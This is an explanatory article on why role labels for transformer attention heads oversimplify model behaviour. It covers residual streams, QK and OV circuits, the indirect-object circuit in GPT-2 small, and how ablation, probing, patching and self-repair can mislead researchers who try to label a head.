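# Why Role Labels for Attention Heads Oversimplify What Language Models Do

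## What an attention head computes and how it gets a role label

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Most such models are transformers, a 2017 design that stacks many similar layers. Each layer contains small parallel units called attention heads, which copy information from some places in the text to others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, often give a head a short name for what it seems to do, such as "induction head" or "name mover". These role labels are useful, and some rest on careful experiments, but they also simplify. To see where, one has to know what a head computes and what researchers do before they name it.

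### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research on attention heads, the list has 768 entries. The vector at each token position then passes through the layers, and each layer adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it.

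A layer has two parts. The attention heads come first and move information between positions. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum,

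$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the starting vector and the other terms are everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. The sum leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each part reads it; for any given input this amounts to little more than a change of scale, so most researchers drop it from the notation.

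### Inside one head

Take a single head and a single position $i$ in the text, with residual-stream vector $x_i$. The head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. It multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector $x_j$ at every position up to and including $i$ by $W_K$ to get a key for each. Queries and keys are short vectors of length $d_\text{head}$, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$, gives a score for that pair of positions. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

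$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_\text{head}}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_\text{head}}\right)}.$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The full grid of weights $A$ is the head's attention pattern. When researchers write that a head "attends" to a token, they mean that the token's weight is large.

The other two matrices determine what the head copies. Multiplying each $x_j$ by $W_V$ gives a value vector, again of length 64. The head averages the values using the attention weights and multiplies the result by $W_O$, which brings it back to the full width of the residual stream:

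$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j.$$

That vector is the head's whole contribution at position $i$. Current models vary the details (in Llama 3, for instance, groups of heads share their keys and values), but the steps are largely the same.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices act only in pairs. The score depends on $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, so the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head takes from the attended positions and how it writes it to the output. In GPT-2 small each product is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank (the number of independent directions it can act on) is at most $d_\text{head} = 64$, because the head's queries, keys and values have only 64 numbers each. A head therefore reads from and writes to only small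 subspaces of the stream, and two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap.

To justify studying the two circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues propose running the model twice, first to record every attention pattern and then with the patterns fixed at the recorded values. In a model with only attention layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Separating the circuits also explains some odd mistakes. In a one-layer model, a head's QK circuit can relate an earlier token to the current one, and its OV circuit can relate the earlier token to the predicted one, but nothing in the head relates all three. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

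Anyone can plot an attention pattern as a grid, but the value vectors are dense lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, so *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half of the head. Many role labels rely on the attention pattern. The clearest example is "previous-token head", which means a head that attends mainly to the token just before the current one. The name doesn't specify what the head copies from that token.

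### Adding heads together and chaining them

In the usual description of a transformer, a layer stacks its heads' averaged values into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and the same calculation becomes a sum:

$$\text{Attn}(x) = h^1(x) + h^2(x) + \dots + h^H(x).$$

Heads in the same layer don't use each other's outputs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its attention layers add 144 separate terms to the residual stream, and a researcher can remove any one of them and see what changes. This makes it tempting to study a model one head at a time. Heads and MLP layers became the usual parts of a circuit, which is a small set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour.

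The separate terms in a sum need not be meaningful on their own, though. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on six-token sequences containing two names, one of them repeated, where the model has to output the name that appears once. A one-layer model with a single head gave each name a probability of about one half. With two heads, it made no errors. One head wrote roughly "correct name plus wrong name" and the other roughly "correct name minus wrong name", so the wrong name largely cancelled when the model added them. The division was not perfectly clean, because the second head's output also had a component along the sum. Labeling the first head "copies both names" would be accurate, but it would not explain how the model gets the task right, because the answer depends on both heads together.

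Heads in different layers interact more directly, because a later head reads a stream that already contains the earlier heads' output. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and divide it into three kinds, according to whether the earlier output changes the later head's queries, keys or values. Q-composition and K-composition alter where the later head attends, while V-composition alters what it moves. Two heads joined by V-composition behave like one extra head, with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and output matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. The number of these "virtual" heads grows with the square of the number of layers, although they mattered little in the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed.

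Induction heads rely on K-composition. Suppose the text runs "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". In an early layer, a previous-token head at "sat" attends to "cat" and writes information about "cat" into the stream at "sat". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" computes a query from "cat", which best matches the key at "sat" because that position now carries information about "cat". The induction head attends to "sat" and copies it, which raises the logit of "sat" as the next token. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They concede that the earlier paper was vague about the definition, because it had found a cluster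 of behaviours that tended to occur together and named the heads that showed them.

The previous-token head matters in this pair because its output affects the keys of a head in a later layer. Nobody could learn that by studying the previous-token head in isolation. From its attention pattern alone, one would conclude that it supplies the model with the previous word.

### Evidence for a label

The earliest labels came from attention patterns. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how researchers in 2019 found heads that link verbs to their objects or pronouns to the nouns they refer to. Within the year, critics showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction, and that removing a heavily attended token often changed little while removing a lightly attended one sometimes ruined the output. An attention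 pattern can suggest what a head does, but researchers have to intervene on the head to find out whether the model depends on it.

The bluntest way to test what a part of the model does is ablation, which removes the part's output or replaces it with a neutral value, then measures how the model's predictions change. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. This can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so many researchers prefer mean ablation, which substitutes the part's average output over some set of texts. The choice of texts matters because the average preserves whatever is constant across them.

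Activation patching overwrites some of a model's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" to see the ordinary answer. The experimenter then runs the second prompt again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the first run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

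### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known set of role labels comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated subject 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56. Every later experiment used this margin, called the logit difference, as its metric.

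A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 heads do something very similar. They worked backwards from the output with a version of activation patching they call path patching. It changes what one head sends directly to a chosen target while holding the other heads fixed. They took the replacement activations from matching sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats and so no answer stands out. If patching a head this way shrank the logit difference, the head had been contributing something the task needs.

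When applied to the logits, the method picked out three heads near the end of the model, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero). From the last token, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this in two ways. Across 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They also multiplied the stream at each name's position by the head's OV matrix, to simulate a head attending only to that name, and checked whether the name's logit was among the five highest. It was more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They therefore called these heads name movers.

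To find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John, Wang and colleagues patched the routes into their queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John", so they named them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. These heads attend from the last token to the second "John" and pass on both the name to avoid and the position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that changed one and kept the other. With a random name but the right position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the wrong position, it fell to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary". The heads' effect therefore depends mostly on position, which would be hard to guess from their label.

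The S-inhibition heads get the position from two kinds of earlier heads. Some attend from the second "John" to the first, and Wang and colleagues called these duplicate-token heads. Others attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", as an induction head would, and depend on previous-token heads to find it. The table lists all seven types, with positions from the example sentence.

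| Head type | Heads | Attends | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" to the first "John" | copies information about "John" one position along |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | gives the same signal by another route |
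| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from "to" to the second "John" | turns the name movers' queries away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from "to" to "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from "to" to the names | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | varies | takes over if the name movers are missing |

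The evidence for these names is uneven, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They checked the "name mover" label against the head's attention, output and weights. The "duplicate-token" label rests mostly on attention patterns, and they list checks on the weights that they had no time to run. On random repeated tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend strongly to the earlier copy, but head 0.10 does not. On ordinary web text, head 0.10 mostly attends to the current token, and attends to an earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name. It has the same label as the other two (with "fuzzy" in front, in the appendix), although its behavior is narrower.

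### The head and its name

All of these names describe behaviour on one family of sentences, which Wang and colleagues built from 15 templates. They also found that on repeated random tokens, where there is no indirect object to find, most of the name movers still raise the logit of the correct next token. Induction heads were originally described as copying a token into the prediction, but in this circuit their output serves as a pointer to a position. MLP layers have no labels in the circuit, yet when Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP layer after the first, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

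The design of attention heads also gives reasons to doubt role labels. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head is a rather large unit, with one attention pattern and 64 or more dimensions for copying information, while many useful jobs, such as carrying forward whether a passage is in the past or present tense, need far less room. A model trained to predict well might therefore fit several small jobs into one head. Researchers call a head polysemantic if it does several unrelated jobs in different contexts, by analogy with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A model might also have more attention jobs than heads and spread each job over several heads, a hypothesis known as attention superposition.

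Self-repair and attention sinks can both mislead an experimenter about what a head does. In self-repair, later parts of a model tend to compensate for an ablated part, as the backup name movers do, so an important head can look unimportant. An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives most of a head's attention when the head has little to contribute, so the strong preference in the attention pattern means almost nothing.

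Many researchers are dissatisfied with heads and neurons as units and have looked for smaller ones. The most common candidate is the feature, a direction in a model's activations that represents one recognisable property of the text. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the model's behaviour accordingly. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of directions. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, and a training penalty keeps most entries at zero for any given token.

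"Name mover" accurately describes what head 9.9 does on the sentences that Wang and colleagues studied, and their tests for it were good. But GPT-2 small runs the head on every token of every text it processes, and very few of those texts resemble the sentences in the study. The label doesn't describe what the head does on the rest.

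## What the tests behind a role label show and what they miss

Researchers support role labels with several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others. The least demanding test is a score computed from the attention pattern. The next is a linear readout of the information in a head's activation, followed by ablation, and then a repair test in which the experimenter ablates a head and puts its own activation back. The most demanding test moves the activation into a different prompt to see whether the head's supposed role moves too. Heads often pass the easier tests and fail this last one. Self-repair also distorts the results of ablation.

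### Scores with a cut-off

To label hundreds of heads at once, researchers usually compute a few numbers from each head's attention pattern and compare them with cut-offs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for all 1,088 heads in five models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. Each input was a string of unrelated words in which a five-word sequence occurred twice, and the model had to output the word that followed the sequence the first time.

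For each head, they averaged how much attention the last position pays to the token just before it, to the first position, and to the earlier copy of the current token. They labeled a head "previous token" if the first average exceeded 0.20, "sink" if the second exceeded 0.30, and "induction" if the third exceeded 0.15. The winning score, divided by its own cut-off, also had to be at least 1.5 times the runner-up. They labeled most heads with no clear winner "diffuse".

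Other researchers could reasonably have chosen different cut-offs. When Makou and colleagues halved or doubled the three they used, 7 to 35% of the labels changed, depending on the model and the change. They also ran the same task on three separate random samples of words, and the labels agreed across samples for 77 to 87% of heads, while the labels for the rest depended on which words were drawn.

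The number of induction heads also depends on how the score is defined. A score for attention to the earlier copy of the current token measures the duplicate-token pattern, whereas the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described attend to the token after that copy. By the percentages that Makou and colleagues report, about 27 heads carry the induction label under the first definition, while 100 heads show the pattern that Olsson and colleagues described. The two classifications agree for 86.9% of all heads, but a high rate of agreement is easy to reach because most heads in these models are sinks or diffuse.

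Claims about groups of heads hold up better than claims about single heads. Makou and colleagues found that, at every cut-off they tried, previous-token heads were over-represented in the part of the copying circuit that all conditions shared. When a single head passes a test, this shows only that its average attention to a certain place, on the inputs tested, exceeds a number that the analyst chose.

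### Different circuits, same computation

In that study, the labels were secondary to the question of whether two different-looking circuits are evidence of two different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how common they are in Pythia's training text, added a mixed control condition, and ran an automatic circuit-finding algorithm on each. The algorithm tests the connections between heads and MLP layers one at a time. It replaces the activation passing along a connection with the one from a scrambled prompt, and drops the connection if the output barely changes. Five models, five conditions and three samples of words gave 75 circuits.

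Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. From these differences, a researcher could easily have concluded that the models use special mechanisms for rare words.

To test that reading, Makou and colleagues took the connections found in all five conditions, added those found only for one band, and measured accuracy on every band. The added connections helped the other bands 81 to 97% as much as they helped their own. By themselves, the added connections solved essentially none of the examples, and only 1 or 2% of them appeared in all three samples. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the algorithm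 picks different routes on different runs even though the routes perform the same function.

To check that their tests could detect real specialization, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. The word-frequency result covers only connections between whole components, so a model could still treat rare words differently at particular token positions or in particular features inside a head.

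A head's presence in a discovered circuit is weaker evidence for a role label than it seems, because another run might have selected a different head. The usual way of scoring a circuit makes this hard to notice, because it keeps all the outgoing connections of each selected component, including those the algorithm rejected. In the largest model, this raised the apparent accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

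### Reading information from a head

An attention score doesn't show what the head copies. To find out what information the head's output contains, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from activations. The most thorough comparison of probes with stronger tests is *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026). It covers three models trained to follow instructions, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The prompts belong to five families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), the order of dates, and adding or subtracting clock times. Questions about plain facts, such as capital cities, served as a further control.

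Quirke used ablation to choose the five most relevant heads for each model and family. A probe on the combined outputs of those five heads then identified the family of a new prompt with 76% to 93% accuracy. Some single heads also carried finer detail. In Llama, the output of head 19 in layer 28 (L28H19) indicated which kind of digit question the prompt contained 92% of the time.

A successful probe shows that information is available at some point in the network, but not that the model uses it there. The researcher attaches the probe, and the model may have no part that reads the same information. The probe result for L28H19 is therefore not enough to call it a head for digit properties, since a head that copies from a prompt about digits will almost certainly pick up some trace of the topic. Quirke also compared prompts with the same answer but different computations, and found that some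 of the strongest directions in the heads' outputs tracked the surface of the prompt more than the computation.

### Ablation and repair

Ablation does show that a model uses a head. Quirke set each head's output to zero at every token position and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. A head's selectivity is the fall on its target family of prompts minus the largest fall on any other family. Including the factual questions, there were 18 combinations of model and family. In 13 of them, Quirke found a set of five heads whose removal hurt the target family much more than the others. In two more, the damage was broader, and the other three failed the test.

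Passing the ablation test shows that a certain behaviour depends on the head, for these prompts and this way of removing it. It doesn't show what the head contributes. The repair test narrows this down a little. The experimenter ablates the head everywhere, then restores its original activation either only at the prompt positions or only at the positions where the model produces the answer. If restoring the prompt positions undoes most of the damage, the model relies on the head while it processes the question.

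Head L23H12 in Qwen shows how further tests can change a label. It ranked first in the ablation ranking for arithmetic, and removing it lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 0.259. Restoring it at the prompt positions reversed 2% of that drop, while restoring it at the answer positions reversed all of it. On a larger set of 120 arithmetic prompts, ablation lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on the control families by up to 10.0 points, mostly on questions about time. The label "arithmetic head", which the first experiment suggested, would therefore have been wrong. Quirke describes the head as local support for the answer.

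The repair test puts back everything the head normally writes at those positions, so it can't single out the part that matters. Restoring a head that merely keeps the general context of a question available will work just as well as restoring one that stores the instruction "add".

### Moving an activation into another prompt

If a head stores which operation the model should carry out, then moving its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt should push the model towards adding. Quirke tested this with pairs of prompts that share a template and a set of candidate answers but differ in the operation.

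Some movement in the scores is almost inevitable when an experimenter overwrites part of a network, so the controls carry much of the weight:

- In the same-computation control, the activation comes from a differently worded prompt that needs the same operation as the target. If this moves the scores as much as the real transfer, the effect isn't about the operation.
- In the same-answer control, the two prompts need different operations but have the same answer. Movement here points to the answer itself, or to something general about the prompt.
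- In the same-prompt control, the target receives its own activation, which should change nothing.

Quirke also ran controls with random changes of matched size. An effect counted as a transfer only if it was larger than in the controls and changed which answer the model ranked first.

Time arithmetic in Qwen looked like a promising case. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which divides its probability by about 6.5. The worst damage to any control family was 0.486 nats, a factor of about 1.6. For the leading head, L0H0 (the first head of the first layer), restoring its activations at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, while restoring them at the answer positions repaired only 6%. The probe could also detect task information in the selected heads.

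Quirke's next test found no sign that L0H0 carries a specific instruction to add, although the earlier evidence suggests that it represents the requested time operation. Quirke moved the head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a matching time-subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209. In the control, an activation from a prompt with the same computation raised it by 1.338. The scores of unrelated candidates rose too, including answers in an impossible format. The head had carried over the general context of the source prompt.

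The other heads that mattered during the prompt did no better. In the table, a repair of 1.00 means restoring the prompt activations undid all the damage. The last column gives the change in log-probability of the source prompt's answer.

| Model and family | Head | Repair from the prompt | Effect of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
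| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | broad, with similar movement in the controls |

None of the heads that Quirke put through the full sequence of tests passed all of them. The closest to passing were a few directions in the output of Qwen's L14H15, which carry information about ordered choices such as largest and smallest. Strengthening these directions raised the log-probability of the source answer by 0.222, but it changed no answers on a set of close calls, where a small increase should have been enough.

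### How far the negative result reaches

Quirke is cautious about what these failures show. The full transfer test covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family, although every model and every family appears at least once. Each family has just 25 items built from fixed templates, and the head-transfer results lack full confidence intervals. The experiments also leave out larger models and reasoning models. The tests target single heads and small sets of heads, so an operation could still be located in the MLP layers, in a direction of the residual stream, or in a larger set of heads.

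A deeper concern is that the test might have missed a transferable state even if there were one. Quirke tried two positive controls. The first used a function vector, a direction that earlier researchers had found to carry a task from one prompt to another. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task unspecified raised the success rate on comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The head transfers are much closer to this second case, because their target prompts already state their own operation.

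For the second control, Quirke trained a tiny two-layer transformer to add and subtract single digits, three times from different random starts. In one of the three, a compact internal state carried the operation, and the intervention made the model switch operations in 94% of cases, against 33% for the strongest random control. The other two networks formed no strong state, so the method couldn't be tested on them. The method can work, but Quirke has no example of it recovering a known operation from an attention head in a full-size model. The result shows that necessity, readable information and repair don't guarantee transfer, but the heads may still have a transferable state.

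Transfer may also not be a fair standard for every label. "Previous-token head" describes where a head attends, and people who use the name don't claim that the head's activation would make sense in another text. Transfer matters for labels that imply a head carries content that should work in other texts, such as "the head that selects addition".

### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Activation patching can also give false positives. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described one way this can happen when an experiment patches only a chosen direction of an activation. The patch can change the output through a dormant pathway, which could influence the answer but plays no part in how the model normally produces it.

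An invented example with two numbers shows how. Suppose an activation is $(1, 0)$ on one prompt and $(-1, 0)$ on another. The first number distinguishes the prompts, but no later part of the model reads it. Later parts do read the second number, but it is always zero. Neither number explains the model's behaviour. Now an experimenter patches the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the first prompt into the second. The projections onto $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is

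$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, and the output changes with it. The experimenter would probably conclude that the diagonal direction carries the relevant information, although the model never used it. Patching the entire activation would have given $(1, 0)$ and left the output unchanged.

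Researchers disagree about how often this spoils real experiments, and some have contested Makelov and colleagues' interpretation. Still, it is a reason to be wary when a small direction inside a head has a strong effect and the whole head has little.

### Self-repair

Ablation has a different weakness called self-repair, in which other heads compensate for the ones removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the margin between the correct name's logit and the other name's fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight known backup name movers roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. With the name movers removed, holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

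To measure self-repair, researchers compare two quantities. The direct effect of a head is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. The total effect is how far that logit changes when the experimenter ablates the head and lets everything downstream respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

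where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect.

In an invented example, a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token. When an experimenter ablates it, the logit falls by only 0.6 because later heads compensate. The self-repair is $-0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4$. Someone who looked only at the ablation result would rank this head below one that adds 1.0 and has no backup.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. They gave the model factual prompts and replaced the output of one whole attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, one would expect it to be at least as large, because the ablation removes the layer's own contribution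 and may also break later parts.

In the examples McGrath and colleagues describe in detail, one later attention layer sharply increased its contribution, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers, which had been suppressing the most likely token, also suppressed it less. They named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, but they admit that the comparison is loose because sometimes only one head grows in importance and the compensation is partial on average.

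The developers of this model trained it without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards the network for having spares. Self-repair must therefore have some other source, at least in this model.

### Where the compensation comes from

Ablating whole layers on factual prompts is a fairly special case. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, so that the model did better without the head. For L20H14 in Pythia-410M, which has a sizeable direct effect, the change in logits after ablation was not clearly related to that effect.

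Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, which seems impossible at first. In that model the attention heads and the MLP of a layer work side by side, so no head or MLP comes after the last heads to compensate for them. The explanation is the rescaling step, called layer normalisation. Just before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's overall size. An ablated head usually leaves a smaller stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets a boost. For a head in the last layer,

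$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and the scale ratio is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5$, or about −0.21. The drop is less than half of what the head contributed, even though no other head or neuron has reacted. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair of direct effects to this rescaling.

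Part of the remaining self-repair comes from what Rushing and Nanda call erasure neurons, which are MLP neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head has written. When the head is ablated, these neurons have less to cancel, so some of the lost logit comes back. A few neurons produce most of this effect on any given prompt, but they vary between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

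*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most compensation after an ablation comes from counterweights, parts of the model that constantly push against an earlier part, rather than from spare parts that switch on. On this view, ablating the earlier part releases opposition that was already there.

They tested the idea on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in those neurons by steps, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution of later units at each step. A spare part that waits for a failure should stay flat and then rise. Most units followed a straight line instead,

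$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\text{own}$ is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. A negative slope $\gamma$ marks a counterweight, because the unit contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the values in between fairly well. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

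The disagreement affects how to interpret the invented head described earlier. If the later heads add 1.4 only after the ablation, the head normally contributes the full 2.0, and ablation underestimates it. If they always subtract 1.4 in response to the head, its net contribution is 0.6, so ablation measures the net effect correctly and the direct effect is misleading.

Gong and colleagues' backup heads already favoured the correct name before the ablation, but this doesn't settle the question, because a unit can help overall and still have a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues also studied mainly one task, and chose units because their outputs relate to words like "true" and "false". In their models, layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below the share that Rushing and Nanda estimated for ordinary text, so the mix of causes may well depend on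 the task and the intervention.

Other recent results suggest that both descriptions are partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) from Pythia-410M, one after another. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so. Blocking only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the selected backups did not produce the same response, so the effect of the removals seems to reach the backups partly through other components.

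Training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for head 9.9, one of the three name movers, increased as the researchers trained GPT-2 small further on indirect-object sentences. They suspect that the extra training created more backup name movers but haven't confirmed it.

### Finding a head that has yet to act

Backup heads are also hard to label correctly. A head that does nothing until another head fails will look irrelevant in every test that removes one head at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and a useless head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on those quantities can distinguish them, however careful the measurement.

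One test ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grows. A head scores zero if ablating it has the same effect both times, whether the head is important or useless.

On the indirect-object task, this ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Freezing the normalisation factors raised the score to 0.983, so rescaling probably did not produce the result.

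The method worked less well elsewhere. In twelve tests on four kinds of heads, the ranking agreed with an independent measure of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The analyst also has to know which main heads to remove before starting the search.

### Errors in both directions

Ablation can make a head look less important than it is, mainly because of self-repair. A backup can hide most of the effect of removing a head without being a perfect copy. *HydraHead* (2026) includes the same warning about its own ranking of heads by how much the output suffers without each one. Similarly, if two heads can each do the job alone, removing either one changes little. Kadem and Zheng point out that the usual criteria for a faithful explanation assume that the effect of removing one part doesn't depend on which others are present. That assumption often fails in a transformer.

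Ablation can also make a head look more important or more specialised than it is. With zero ablation, some of the damage may come from giving later layers an unnatural input rather than from losing the head's function. A head may also provide general support that many tasks need. L23H12 in Qwen does this, but it looks like an arithmetic head when tested only on arithmetic.

The measured effect of removing a head can even have the wrong sign. Rushing and Nanda found cases in Pythia-160M where zeroing a head that was helping the correct token raised that token's logit, purely because of normalisation. In Makou and colleagues' word-frequency circuits, the result depended on what replaced the activations. Connections showed a small advantage on their own band that was statistically reliable with activations from scrambled prompts, but it nearly vanished with zeros and was not significant with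 averages.

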